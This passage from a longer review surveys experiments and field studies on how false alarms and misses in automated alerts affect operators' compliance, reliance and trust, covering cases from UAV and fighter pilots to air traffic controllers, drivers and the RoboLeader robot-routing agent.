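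*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) used eye tracking in a similar simulator, which gives a better idea of how pilots spend their time. The study divided 39 student pilots into four groups: one had no alert, one had a perfect alert, and two had alerts that were 60% reliable. Over the experiment, one of the unreliable alerts produced three false alarms and a miss, and the other produced three misses and a false alarm. Ten system failures occurred, some during simple tracking and some while the pilot was busy inspecting a target.

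| | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of gaze on the system gauges when not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of gaze on the target window when not busy | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |

All four groups detected every failure when they weren't busy. When busy, the pilots with mostly false alarms caught fewer than half of the failures, even though the alert sounded for nearly all of them, while pilots with no alert caught 92%. These percentages are imprecise because each group had only about ten pilots and each pilot saw only a few failures while busy. But the difference in response time between the two unreliable alerts was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

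The pilots whose alarms were mostly false took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, while those with a perfect alert took 4.5 seconds. According to Wickens and colleagues, the false-alarm group then spent about 7.5 seconds longer examining the gauges before responding. More than half of the delay therefore came from finishing other work first, and the rest from cross-checking.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, exposed people to many more errors. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge for failures, which occurred when the needle left the permitted range. This range changed every 30 seconds, so the students had to do some arithmetic to check the needle. Half of the 80 test trials contained a failure.

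The students were again divided into four groups, which had no alert, a perfect alert, an alert prone to false alarms or an alert prone to misses. The alert prone to false alarms sounded in all 40 trials with a failure and in 32 of the 40 without one, so its PPV was 56% and its NPV was 100%. The alert prone to misses detected only eight of the 40 failures but never gave a false alarm. Students with an imperfect alert knew which kind of error to expect.

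The false-alarm group still heeded 93% of true alarms, but took 1.69 seconds to do so, compared with 0.41 seconds for the group with a perfect alert. This gap of 1.3 seconds is about 1.8 times the typical spread between students, which is a very large effect by the usual standards of psychology. The delay did no harm in this task because students had at least 18 seconds to report a failure, but a pilot with a last-minute collision warning would have less time.

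The group was also less accurate, with a d′ of 2.04 compared with 3.03 for students who had no alert. This was partly because students disbelieved true alarms, but they also agreed with 35% of the false ones. Over the whole experiment, each student heeded about 11 false alarms and dismissed only about three true ones. A controller supervising proposed routes who similarly heeded false alarms would reject sound plans.

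### Do false alarms also reduce reliance on silence?

The students with the false-alarm alert had no reason to watch the gauge while the alert was silent, because it never missed a failure. A rational student would have concentrated on the joystick until the alert sounded. To find out whether these students did this, Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error in the seconds before any failure or false alarm.

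The average error was 243 in the false-alarm group and 182 in the miss group, but no more than 131 in the groups with a perfect alert or none. The difference between the false-alarm and miss groups wasn't statistically significant. But in trials with neither a failure nor an alarm, the false-alarm group tracked much worse than the group with a perfect alert (p < 0.01), by about 1.9 times the typical spread between students. Misses didn't reduce compliance. Students responded to the miss-prone alert in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as to a perfect alert.

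Dixon and colleagues took this as evidence that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance. They suggested that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and so may lower trust in the whole system. The noise itself may also be disruptive.

Dixon and colleagues also discuss a more innocent explanation. The false-alarm alert sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so silence at the start of a trial mostly meant that the alarm hadn't sounded yet. A student who expected to have to check the alarm might have looked at the gauge in advance. Dixon and colleagues point out that looking early should have made responses faster, but they were slower. That counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since students may have looked early and still wanted to look again.

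Other experiments differ on whether false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. Rice (2009), in *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation*, had people search aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was between 55% and 100% reliable. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and slightly reduced reliance, while misses greatly reduced reliance and slightly reduced compliance. In the control-room experiments, Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance on the green light. When students had no way to check it, nearly all of them trusted it at NPVs of 86% and above, even when up to 90% of the alarms were false.

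However, the control-room experiments weren't a good test of this question. Because the researchers changed the PPV by changing the share of bad containers, the groups with the most false alarms also had the most trustworthy green lights. The higher NPV could have hidden any general distrust caused by false alarms.

The experiments are more informative about misses. When students could also check the green light, lowering the NPV from 98% to 93% increased the share of green lights they checked from zero to about 40%. When they had the third task, the same change increased it to only about 9%. Students who had the third task therefore relied more on the green light, but they may not have trusted it more.

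### Younger and older adults on a simulated harvester

Sanchez (2006) studied the same question in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, using an alarm that was usually right. Participants steered a simulated agricultural vehicle while a collision avoidance system warned of deer ahead. They could see outside only while holding down the spacebar, which disabled steering, so they had to stop steering whenever they cross-checked the system.

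The hour-long session consisted of 240 events of 15 seconds each. For one group, the system produced ten false alarms and 50 correct alarms, a PPV of 83%. For another, it produced ten misses instead of false alarms. Near the end, each group also saw a single error of the opposite kind. An avoidance manoeuvre in response to a false alarm caused a collision, as did failing to avoid a deer, and each collision lost one acre of harvest. A participant who heeded every alarm without looking would therefore lose ten acres to false alarms, while one who ignored every alarm would lose 50.

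Sanchez found that false alarms and misses led to different patterns of checking, which also depended on whether an alarm was sounding. This is hard to explain if people have only a single level of trust that rises and falls. Sanchez also replotted data from a 2004 experiment by Johnson, in which younger adults had seemed to respond to both kinds of error in the same way when their behavior was averaged over the whole session. Over time, those with mostly false alarms appeared to check more during alarms, and those with mostly misses appeared to check more during silence.

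Older adults also adjusted to the kind of error, but they took longer. Sanchez concluded that they were as willing as younger adults to use automation if it was reliable enough to reduce their workload. Participants gave lower ratings of trust and reliability when the errors were more recent.

Experience with real farm vehicles made people more sceptical. A group of 20 young men who had operated tractors or combine harvesters were less likely than other participants to rely on the alarms. Sanchez's farmers were used to automated machinery, though not to this system. Most laboratory studies use students, who may respond to alarms differently from people who know the job.

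### Why the measure matters

The disagreement about reliance is partly about how to measure it. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students with the false-alarm alert agreed with its correct silences 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a perfect alert. By that measure, false alarms did not noticeably reduce reliance. Measured by tracking error, they did. The two measures can differ because a student may take attention away from tracking to verify a silence and then agree with it.

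The eye-tracking data are also ambiguous. Pilots with mostly false alarms looked at the gauges twice as much as those with a perfect alert, which suggests they relied on the alert less. But they spent almost as much time looking at the target window, so their search for targets hardly suffered. Some of the extra monitoring may also have been justified, because their alert missed one failure.

Agreement rates also lack a baseline, because a person might have made the same decision without the aid. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, addressed this by comparing each person's decisions with and without the aid. Their measure uses the response criterion from signal detection theory:

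c = −0.5 × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

A low c means that a person needs little evidence to report a target. The researchers calculated c separately for trials without a cue, trials with an alert and trials with an all-clear. They then defined:

Compliance = c without a cue − c after an alert

Reliance = c after an all-clear − c without a cue

Suppose a person working without cues reports 70% of real targets and also reports a target in 30% of the images that have none. Her criterion, c, is 0. After an alert, these rates rise to 90% and 60%, so c falls by 0.77, which is her compliance score. After an all-clear, the rates are 50% and 10%, so c is 0.64 higher than it was without cues, and 0.64 is her reliance score. If a cue didn't change her criterion, her score for that cue would be zero, however often she agreed with it.

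In the experiment, 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained it. A red or green cue came before each image in two of the four blocks, and the other two blocks had no cues. Students gained ten points for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one. For two groups, the PPV was 90% and the NPV was either 75% or 95%. For the other two, the NPV was 90% and the PPV was either 75% or 95%. Unlike the control-room experiments, this design could change the credibility of one cue without changing that of the other.

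Changing the PPV clearly affected reliance (p = 0.004, partial η² of about 0.26), but changing the NPV had no detectable effect on compliance. When a quarter of the red cues were false, students showed no measurable reliance on the green ones, although 90% of the green cues were correct in both groups. The same pattern appeared in students' response times but not in their confidence ratings, so a study that used only questionnaires could have missed it.

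This mistake hurt the students' performance. With equal payoffs, a student should demand evidence at least nine times as common among images with the target as among images without it before overruling a green cue that is right 90% of the time. For a student with a d′ of 1.4, roughly what these students achieved alone after some practice, the ideal reliance score is about 1.6. That score should be the same whether the red cues are right 75% or 95% of the time.

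All four groups did worse with the cues than they would have by simply following them. In the groups with a predictive value of 75%, following the cues would have given a d′ of 1.93, but the students reached only about 1.5 to 1.6.

Wiczorek and colleagues doubt that false alarms also reduce reliance on the all-clear merely because they are more noticeable than misses, since both cues were visible in this experiment and feedback after each image revealed both kinds of error. They suggest that students may still have paid more attention to red cues, or may have been so afraid of missing a target that any flaw in the system made them stop relying on the all-clear. Such fear would also fit the excessive checking in the control-room experiments.

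Real conflict detectors are usually silent when they find nothing wrong, so an operator sees no green light and often gets no feedback. The detector's false alarms would then be even more noticeable, relative to its misses, than they were in this experiment. If anything, that should increase the spillover, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

### Ignoring alarms that are usually right

The control-room students heeded or checked most alarms when the PPV was 70% or more. But a recent driving study suggests that people can disregard even fairly reliable alarms when they already have good evidence of their own.

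Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed 48 licensed drivers short clips of real dashboard camera footage. The drivers pressed a key as soon as they saw a hazard that would need an immediate response. Half of the clips contained one. One block of clips had no beeps. In another block of 200 clips, beeps sounded during half of them, and the presence or absence of a beep correctly indicated whether there was a hazard in 80% of clips for one group of drivers and 50% for the other.

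The beeps didn't help either group detect hazards faster or more accurately. Song and Wolfe's Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about 12 to 1 for speed and 19 to 1 for accuracy, which suggests that the null result wasn't simply due to a small sample. The drivers evidently heard the beeps, because in clips without a hazard, a false alarm made them quicker to report no hazard once the clip had ended.

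It was rational for the 50% group to ignore the beeps, because a hazard was equally likely with or without a beep. The other group's alarms had a PPV of 80%, so these drivers could have used the beeps to decide sooner. But they were already finding and locating over 90% of the hazards by themselves, and Meyer and Kuchar's calculations imply that a person whose own evidence is much better than the alarm's gains little by combining the two.

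Song and Wolfe put more weight on the false alarms. In their previous experiment, beeps at the same moment sped up responses, even though 20% of the hazards had no beep. But every clip in that experiment contained a hazard, so no beep could be false, and drivers had to decide only whether the hazard was on the left or the right. The later experiment introduced false alarms and also required drivers to decide whether there was a hazard at all, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to false alarms.

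The number of false alarms may matter as well as the proportion. Drivers in the 80% group heard 20 false alarms in a single session. Song and Wolfe note that drivers still responded to imperfect warnings in several simulator studies, but those studies had no more than eight false alarms. They suggest that people may stop listening after a certain number in a session, an idea they trace to Breznitz. They didn't vary the number independently of the PPV, so this remains a guess.

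The drivers also had nothing to do except watch the road. They could ignore the beeps because they were already looking where a hazard would appear. An operator who is reading a message or handling another aircraft could gain more from an alarm with the same PPV, but would also have less time to check whether it was true.

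## Do air traffic controllers and pilots react in the same way?

Air traffic controllers, like the drivers in Song and Wolfe's experiment, watch for hazards themselves, whether or not an alarm sounds. Their main alarm in the United States is Conflict Alert, which warns that two aircraft are about to come too close. It concerns flights already under way, not proposed routes, so a controller heeds it by changing the path of at least one aircraft and dismisses it by leaving both on their present paths.

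### No cry-wolf effect at five centres

In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 real conflict alerts from en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. They judged 45% of the alerts false, with rates at individual centres ranging from 28% to 58%. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reported 497 alerts from five facilities, 47% of them false.

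The researchers used radar tracks to record whether each alert was true, meaning that a loss of separation was pending, and whether an aircraft then changed its trajectory, which they counted as a response. They also recorded how long the response took and whether the aircraft actually lost separation.

If false alarms had caused a cry-wolf effect, controllers at centres with more false alarms should have ignored more true alerts or responded to them later. Wickens and colleagues found no evidence of either. Controllers at those centres did leave more alerts unanswered, but this would happen even if they responded to every true alert and no false ones, which would leave 28% of alerts unanswered at one centre and 58% at another.

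PPVs at the five centres ranged from 42% to 72%, and people in the experiment by Getty and colleagues mostly responded quickly to alerts with PPVs in that range. The laboratory results therefore give little reason to expect a strong cry-wolf effect at these centres, and the field data can't show how controllers would treat alerts with a much lower PPV.

There are also only five centres' false-alert rates to compare, and controllers were not assigned to centres at random. A centre with complicated traffic might have both more false alerts and more vigilant controllers, which would hide a cry-wolf effect. Losses of separation are rare, so a modest increase would be hard to detect.

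Even deciding which alerts were true is difficult, because a conflict that a controller resolved just before the alert could look like a false alarm. Radar tracks also don't include speech, so a controller who warned both pilots about each other and then decided to wait would appear not to have responded.

### Controllers often act before the alert

Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. This could explain why false alarms did so little harm, since distrust of an alert can't delay an instruction the controller has already given.

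*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a Federal Aviation Administration study, analysed 607 conflict alerts from en route centres and from terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near airports. It used voice recordings, which are better evidence of when controllers acted. Analysts listened to radio and telephone calls from five minutes before each alert to five minutes after it. They counted instructions to turn, traffic warnings to pilots and relevant calls to other controllers as responses.

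Controllers responded to 38% of en route alerts and 56% of terminal alerts. When they responded, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. These figures suggest that controllers acted after the alert for only about one in six alerts.

This supports the explanation that controllers anticipate conflicts, but the two studies may not be independent, because both used five en route centres and Wickens commented on the FAA's data analysis.

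Because controllers anticipate most conflicts, the two studies also provide limited evidence about the cry-wolf effect. An alert is most useful when the controller hasn't noticed the conflict, and few cases in the data are like that. The FAA commissioned its study after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, in which controllers seemed to have missed an alert or not responded to it properly. The National Transportation Safety Board had reached similar conclusions in 11 accident investigations between 2002 and 2006. Accident investigations cover only failures and samples of ordinary alerts include very few, so neither can be used to estimate how often controllers fail to respond to an alert they need.

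In the FAA sample, 311 of the 607 alerts received no response, and none of those 311 led to an operational error, which is a loss of required separation caused by a controller. That is reassuring, but even if the alerts were independent, zero errors in 311 cases would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1%.

Many of these alerts probably needed no response. About half of the aircraft in the en route alerts and 43% of those in the terminal alerts had a special status. Some, for example, were military aircraft in reserved airspace or training flights whose manoeuvres the controller had already agreed to. But Allendoerfer and colleagues acknowledge that a controller may not have seen or heard an alert.

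Controllers sometimes wait on purpose, too. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) describes controllers who respond to an alert but don't act until they know more. In the 2007 data, a third of the terminal conflict alerts with a measurable duration lasted more than 35 seconds. The researchers suspect that controllers were letting these situations develop before changing any aircraft's path, so a slow response isn't necessarily a sign of distrust.

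Conflicts are harder to anticipate when their geometry is difficult to picture. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers relied more on the alerting system for these conflicts but complied with it less. The lower compliance is puzzling because an operator with weak evidence of her own should usually give the alarm more weight. It would make sense if alerts about these conflicts were more often false, or if controllers needed longer to check them. Wickens and colleagues suggest modifying the system to help with these conflicts, but see no need to change its algorithms substantially.

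### How many alerts are false?

Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted a bigger change, urging the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority. They estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, almost twice the share that Wickens and colleagues called false.

Much of the gap comes from how nuisance alerts are defined. A nuisance alert gives the controller no useful information, but it can still concern a real conflict, such as one she is already resolving. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, point out that controllers have no way to tell the software that they have dealt with a problem. An alert can therefore sound after the controller has acted but before the system detects the aircraft's turn.

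The FAA estimate appears to combine alerts that controllers did not respond to with alerts that came after they had already acted. Controllers did not respond to 62% of en route alerts and had already acted before about two thirds of the other 38%, for a total of 87%. The same calculation gives just over 81% for terminal alerts. This method counts every unanswered alert as a nuisance, including any that a controller overlooked.

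The same researchers give a more conservative estimate in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008), where they call 62% of en route conflict alerts and 44% of terminal ones unnecessary. These match the percentages that received no response in the 2007 study. The researchers deliberately chose sectors and hours with many alerts, so these percentages may not apply to an ordinary shift.

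The two teams made different recommendations partly because they worried about different harms. Allendoerfer and colleagues cited research from hospitals, driving and other fields to argue that nuisance alerts could desensitise controllers, an effect Wickens and colleagues didn't find. Allendoerfer's team also objected to the interruptions, which take up attention even if controllers never miss a true alert. Controllers who are good at anticipating conflicts may therefore still find their alarms hard to work with. Accident investigators once found that someone at an FAA facility had muffled the loudspeaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape.

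Results from a NASA prototype suggest that better information could remove many false alerts. Tang reports in *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace* that 8% of the prototype's separation alerts were false, compared with 85% of the alerts from the existing Conflict Alert system. Terminal traffic is hard to predict because aircraft make large turns as they line up to land. A system without data on a planned turn may warn of a conflict that the turn will prevent. The prototype uses flight plans, standard arrival and departure routes, and altitude clearances to predict where each aircraft will go.

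However, the two percentages measure different kinds of alert on different data. The 8% comes from recorded simulations with human participants and covers warnings that two aircraft on instrument flight plans will breach the full separation standard. The 85% comes from full days of real traffic at two terminal facilities and covers Conflict Alert's safety warnings, which use much smaller distances. Tang made a more direct comparison by running the same real traffic through the prototype, which avoided Conflict Alert's false alerts.

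Tang gives no miss rate for the prototype, explaining that the true trajectories in real traffic are unknown because controllers intervene. Without a miss rate, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from greater sensitivity and how much from a stricter criterion. The prototype's single-path prediction, for example, reduces false alerts but slightly shortens warning time. Tang also tested the software on recorded traffic, so the comparison doesn't show whether controllers would respond differently to the better alerts.

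Conflict Alert's small distance thresholds suggest another reason terminal controllers act early. In most terminal airspace, the system warns of aircraft coming within 1.2 nautical miles horizontally and 375 feet vertically, while the usual horizontal separation standard is 3 miles. According to Tang, its alerts tend to come after the aircraft have already lost standard separation. A controller who waited for the alert would often be too late, however much she trusted it.

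### An alarm with two true alerts in 11 months

Diack, Blundell and Li describe a far less believable alarm in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*. This short-term conflict alert sounded 315 times in West African upper airspace between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed the records and judged 313 of the alerts false, or 99.4%, although the paper's abstract has 99.9% and its main text has 99.99%.

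Most of these errors occurred because the system registered aircraft that weren't there, not because it mispredicted flight paths. In 229 cases, it received one aircraft's position from both radar and the aircraft's own broadcasts, failed to match the two, and treated them as two aircraft in the same place. Another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft.

The other 57 alerts involved two aircraft, but 55 of these pairs were adequately separated. Diack and colleagues attribute these false alerts to the controllers sometimes closing an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left their airspace. They probably did this to reduce the number of flights they had to manage. The system could then raise an alarm about another aircraft nearby, even when the two were the required 1,000 feet apart.

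With the invented values used earlier (L = 100, R = 5 and k = 1), an operator should check an alarm only if its PPV is above about 1%. The PPV here is 0.6%, so it might be rational for a controller to ignore the alarm altogether if she couldn't tell one alert from another. But she may be able to see at a glance that two labels belong to the same aircraft. Once she has ruled out the alerts that involve fewer than two aircraft, the PPV of the rest is 2 in 57, or 3.5%, which is high enough to justify a proper check.

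In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 said they usually analysed the alert before acknowledging it, while seven said they simply suppressed it. Nineteen also said the false alerts increased their workload, and ten said the false alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic situation.

The seven controllers who suppressed alerts are the clearest sign of a cry-wolf effect in these field data, but the survey relied on self-reports. With only two true alerts in 11 months, nobody could have measured whether controllers had become slower or less likely to respond to true alerts. There were no recorded incidents, and Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers anticipated conflicts with the help of other, more accurate alerts, including a flight-plan conflict probe. Suppressing the inaccurate alerts would be less dangerous if these other alerts covered the same conflicts.

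### Student pilots with a traffic display

Airline pilots normally depend on controllers to keep them apart from other traffic, but a cockpit traffic display lets them look for conflicts themselves. In each of Wickens and Colcombe's two experiments, 12 student pilots used such a display while doing a tracking task that stood in for flying. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilots had to click on any that would pass within three miles. The second experiment used the alert with the lower threshold.

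The extra false alarms had only a small effect on response times. The averages in the two experiments, 8.9 and 9.5 seconds, did not differ significantly. Pilots whose alert gave more false alarms were about one second slower when the tracking task was easy. They also appeared to be about one second slower when the alert had an intermediate "maybe" level, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.07).

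In other respects, the pilots with more false alarms did better. Their average tracking error was 245, versus 274 in the first experiment, which fits the idea that they spent less time looking for missed conflicts. They also distinguished conflicts from harmless traffic much more accurately, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89.

This wasn't a severe test of the cry-wolf effect because, for the simple two-level alert, lowering the threshold reduced the share of alarms that were correct (PPV) only from 78% to 72%, while the share of non-alarms that were correct (NPV) rose from 71% to 82%. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the result to systems in which most alarms are false.

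The improvement in accuracy is also too large to have come from the alert alone. When two independent sources of evidence are combined perfectly, the square of their joint d′ is the sum of the squares of their separate d′ values. To reach 3.38 with an alert whose d′ was about 1.5, the pilots would have needed a d′ of about 3.0 on their own, well above the joint d′ of pilots and alert in the first experiment. Wickens and Colcombe think that responding later may have helped, because conflicts become clearer with time, but they leave much of the improvement unexplained. The two experiments used different pilots, so differences between the groups may also have contributed.

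### Fighter pilots under missile attack

False alarms did more harm in a more dangerous simulated setting. In *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, Cafarelli and Hansman (1998) had US Air Force F-16 pilots fly combat and non-combat missions in a high-fidelity simulator. The researchers tested a missile-warning sensor with two levels of automation at three false-alarm rates.

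Pilots said they trusted the sensor less as its false-alarm rate rose, and they preferred a lower level of automation. But even those who expressed little trust in the sensor preferred some automation to none. Cafarelli and Hansman attribute this to the balance of benefits and drawbacks in a very difficult and hazardous task.

Pilots kept the sensor on but reacted more slowly to its alerts as the false-alarm rate rose, although the slowdown seemed to level off at higher rates. More missiles also hit their aircraft. Slower reactions could explain this, but false alarms could also have distracted pilots or led them into unnecessary manoeuvres just before a real attack.

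More false alarms made the pilots prefer a lower level of automation. That preference may have made matters worse, because a higher level improved their chances of survival in the scenarios tested. A questionnaire about trust would have correctly predicted the change in preference but would have been a poor guide to whether the pilots switched the sensor off.

These pilots showed the delayed response that Wickens and colleagues looked for among controllers and didn't find. The difference may have less to do with profession than with the information each group had. A controller can often see two aircraft converging well before Conflict Alert goes off, while a fighter pilot may have little warning of a missile except the sensor. But Ruskin and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Rovira and Parasuraman in which both false alarms and misses harmed controllers' performance. A controller checking an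 unfamiliar route 15 minutes ahead, before any convergence is visible, may be more like the fighter pilot than like a controller watching two aircraft approach each other.

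## Do false alarms change how operators use the automated plan?

Conflict Alert and the fighter pilots' missile sensor gave warnings without proposing a plan. When software also proposes a route, false alarms could affect how the operator treats it in three ways. The operator may act on the false alarms and reject good routes. She may ignore the detector and accept everything the planner proposes. Or she may decide that the whole system is poor and begin to doubt the planner too, even when no alarm has sounded.

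The overall acceptance rate can't distinguish these effects, but a finer breakdown could. The next table uses invented figures, starting with the acceptance rates from the earlier example, after which the detector begins to produce more false alarms.

| | Flagged plans accepted | Unflagged plans accepted | Plans accepted with the detector off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra false alarms | 40% | 90% | 70% |
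| Operators keep heeding alarms | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| Operators ignore the detector | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Operators distrust the planner too | 20% | 70% | 50% |

When false alarms increase, operators who keep heeding alarms accept flagged and unflagged plans at the same rates as before, but they reject more sound plans because the detector flags more of them. Moving from the strictest to the loosest of the three thresholds compared earlier would lower these operators' overall acceptance rate from 88% to 76%.

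Operators who ignore the detector treat flagged and unflagged plans alike. They accept every plan only if they trust the planner enough. Distrust of the planner is easiest to see when the detector is off, because operators can't then be rejecting plans in response to an alarm.

In the 1,000-plan example, an operator who heeds every alarm loses 98 sound plans. An operator who mildly distrusts the planner and rejects one in nine unflagged plans loses just as many, because 882 of the sound plans have no alarm. Ignoring the detector wastes no sound plans but lets through the 19 conflicts it caught. That would be a very poor policy with L = 100, but it was the best one with L = 20.

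### RoboLeader, an agent that detects and plans

In *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011) tested RoboLeader, a software agent that coordinates ground robots and changes their routes as a military mission develops. Chen and Barnes published a fuller account in 2012. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013) reprints that account along with an experiment on a perfectly reliable RoboLeader.

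In the experiment with the perfect agent, 30 people searched video from four or eight robots for insurgents and bombs. Six events in each scenario, such as a blocked road, required a new route. One group had RoboLeader, which drew a new route on the map. Participants could accept the route with a click or change it by dragging its waypoints. The other group planned the new routes themselves.

Missions took 20.7 minutes with RoboLeader and 23.8 minutes without it, not counting the time people spent editing routes. As a rough estimate, a participant who rejected one of its routes and drew her own would have lost half a minute of mission time. RoboLeader didn't significantly improve the search for targets.

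The experiment with an unreliable agent had 40 participants in four groups of ten. Each person supervised four robots, looked for insurgents, monitored four gauges and answered questions over a simulated radio. The groups differed in the errors RoboLeader made in each scenario.

| RoboLeader's errors and reliability | Events that needed a new route | Necessary changes it recommended | Unnecessary changes it recommended |
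|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 60% | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| False alarms, 90% | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Misses, 60% | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Misses, 90% | 10 | 8 | 0 |

The PPV was therefore 56% in one of the false-alarm groups and 83% in the other. The agent labeled 60% detected only two events in ten, but the label makes sense if the researchers also counted ten occasions when RoboLeader correctly gave no alert.

Participants knew which kind of error to expect. They could also check a recommendation at a glance, because a coloured square appeared on the map for every real event but never for a false alarm.

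The false-alarm groups scored 95% or more on route editing, while the miss groups scored about two thirds at 60% reliability and about three quarters at 90%. The type of error had a very large effect (partial η² of 0.82), but the tasks also differed. The false-alarm groups had to respond to a ready-made route, whereas the miss groups often had to notice the event and draw the route themselves. The higher scores therefore don't mean that people preferred an agent that gave false alarms.

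The score is also ambiguous, because Chen and Barnes describe it both as the share of routes that participants edited and as the share they got right, and they don't separate necessary recommendations from unnecessary ones. A score of 95% could mean that participants accepted almost every recommendation, or that they accepted the necessary ones and rejected the others.

Participants found more insurgents with false alarms than with misses (partial η² of 0.57). But those with misses were better at answering questions about the situation, such as which areas the robots had already searched (partial η² of 0.20). Chen and Barnes infer that people in the miss groups kept watching the map for events RoboLeader might have missed, which improved their knowledge of the map but left less attention for the video. The extra route editing probably didn't cause the miss groups to find fewer insurgents,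 because people who had to draw eight routes didn't find significantly fewer than those who had to draw two.

People who rated themselves poor at focusing and shifting attention had particular trouble with misses. At 60% reliability, they edited 60% of the routes, compared with 73% for people who rated themselves better. Both kinds of people did about equally well when the errors were false alarms. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the false-alarm and miss groups.

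False alarms didn't make people abandon RoboLeader's routes, even when almost half of its recommendations were unnecessary. This may be because the recommendations were easy to check. Chen and Barnes compare their result with a 2009 study by Chen and Terrence, in which participants had to look from one monitor to another to check an alert. In that study, people with good attentional control became less willing to act on alerts when the system often gave false alarms.

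RoboLeader also differs from a separate conflict detector because its alarm comes with a new route. Heeding RoboLeader's alarm means accepting its plan, whereas heeding a conflict detector that flags a proposed route means rejecting the plan. An operator who has stopped believing alarms would therefore accept fewer of RoboLeader's plans but more of the plans that a conflict detector has flagged.

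RoboLeader both detects conflicts and plans routes, so each of its false alarms is also a bad plan. If a participant had rejected its next route, researchers could not have told whether she doubted its detection, its planning or both.

### Does distrust spread from one aid to another?

Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, use the example of a car with several automated functions. If the adaptive cruise control fails, a driver with "component-specific trust" loses confidence only in the cruise control, while a driver with "system-wide trust" also loses confidence in the other functions. Lopez et al. cite a 2009 paper by Keller and Rice for the distinction and say it is unresolved which pattern users follow.

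Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, gave participants eight gauges, each with its own automated aid that made recommendations about failures. One aid was 70% reliable and produced either false alarms or misses, while the other seven were perfect. Participants used the perfect aids less when the unreliable one made errors of either kind. False alarms had a larger effect than misses, reducing both compliance with the perfect aids and reliance on them when they gave no alert.

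The gauge experiment is the best evidence here that false alarms could harm operators' use of a planner, though it is indirect. Its eight aids did the same job on similar gauges, so they were easy to think of as one system. A planner and a conflict detector do different jobs, and an operator may see the planner's routes succeed even while the detector gives false alarms. On the other hand, only one of the eight aids was faulty, whereas an operator with a poor detector and a good planner would find half of her automation unreliable.

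Operators can be right to distrust the planner after false alarms if it shares data with the detector. A planner that used the same faulty tracks as the West African alert, for example, might propose a detour around an aircraft that didn't exist. The gauge aids were separate, so errors in one were no reason to doubt the others.

False alarms caused by a cautious threshold are no reason to doubt the planner's routes. The operator needs to know why the alarms are false to decide how much of the system to distrust, and she can't learn that from the number of false alarms.

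### Can people tell good plans from bad ones?

An operator who dismisses an alarm has to rely on her own judgement of the plan. Two sets of experiments measured how well people judge automated advice when they have no separate detector.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 students and members of the public to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. A recommender presented its preferred vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. It was 90% reliable for about half of the participants and 65% reliable for the rest. It made errors by leaving out a hazard on a vehicle's path or miscalculating a hazard's effect. Some of these errors didn't change which vehicle was better, so Plan A was right more than 90% of the time for the first group and more than 65% of the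 time for the second.

Participants also had to say whether the recommender's information was accurate. The researchers counted accepting a correct plan as a success only if this answer was also right. The success rate was 93% with the more reliable recommender and 88% with the less reliable one, so participants must have accepted correct plans at least that often with each.

A less reliable recommender increased the time people took to make correct decisions from 14.3 to 17.2 seconds. It also reduced their average trust from 3.14 to 2.30 on a five-point scale, a much bigger change than the one in acceptance.

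Half the participants saw more of the recommender's reasoning, including the hazards it had considered. In this group, reliability did not significantly affect how often people accepted correct plans. But they accepted 35% of wrong plans when the recommender was 90% reliable and 24% when it was 65% reliable. A planner with a good record may therefore make people less careful about its rare bad plans, although reliability did not significantly affect how often people rejected wrong plans across the whole experiment.

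Participants did much worse with Caskade, a system that advises on avoiding collisions between ships. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports two experiments, the first with 72 students and the second with 56. Caskade recommended a left or right turn, and students had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a manoeuvre.

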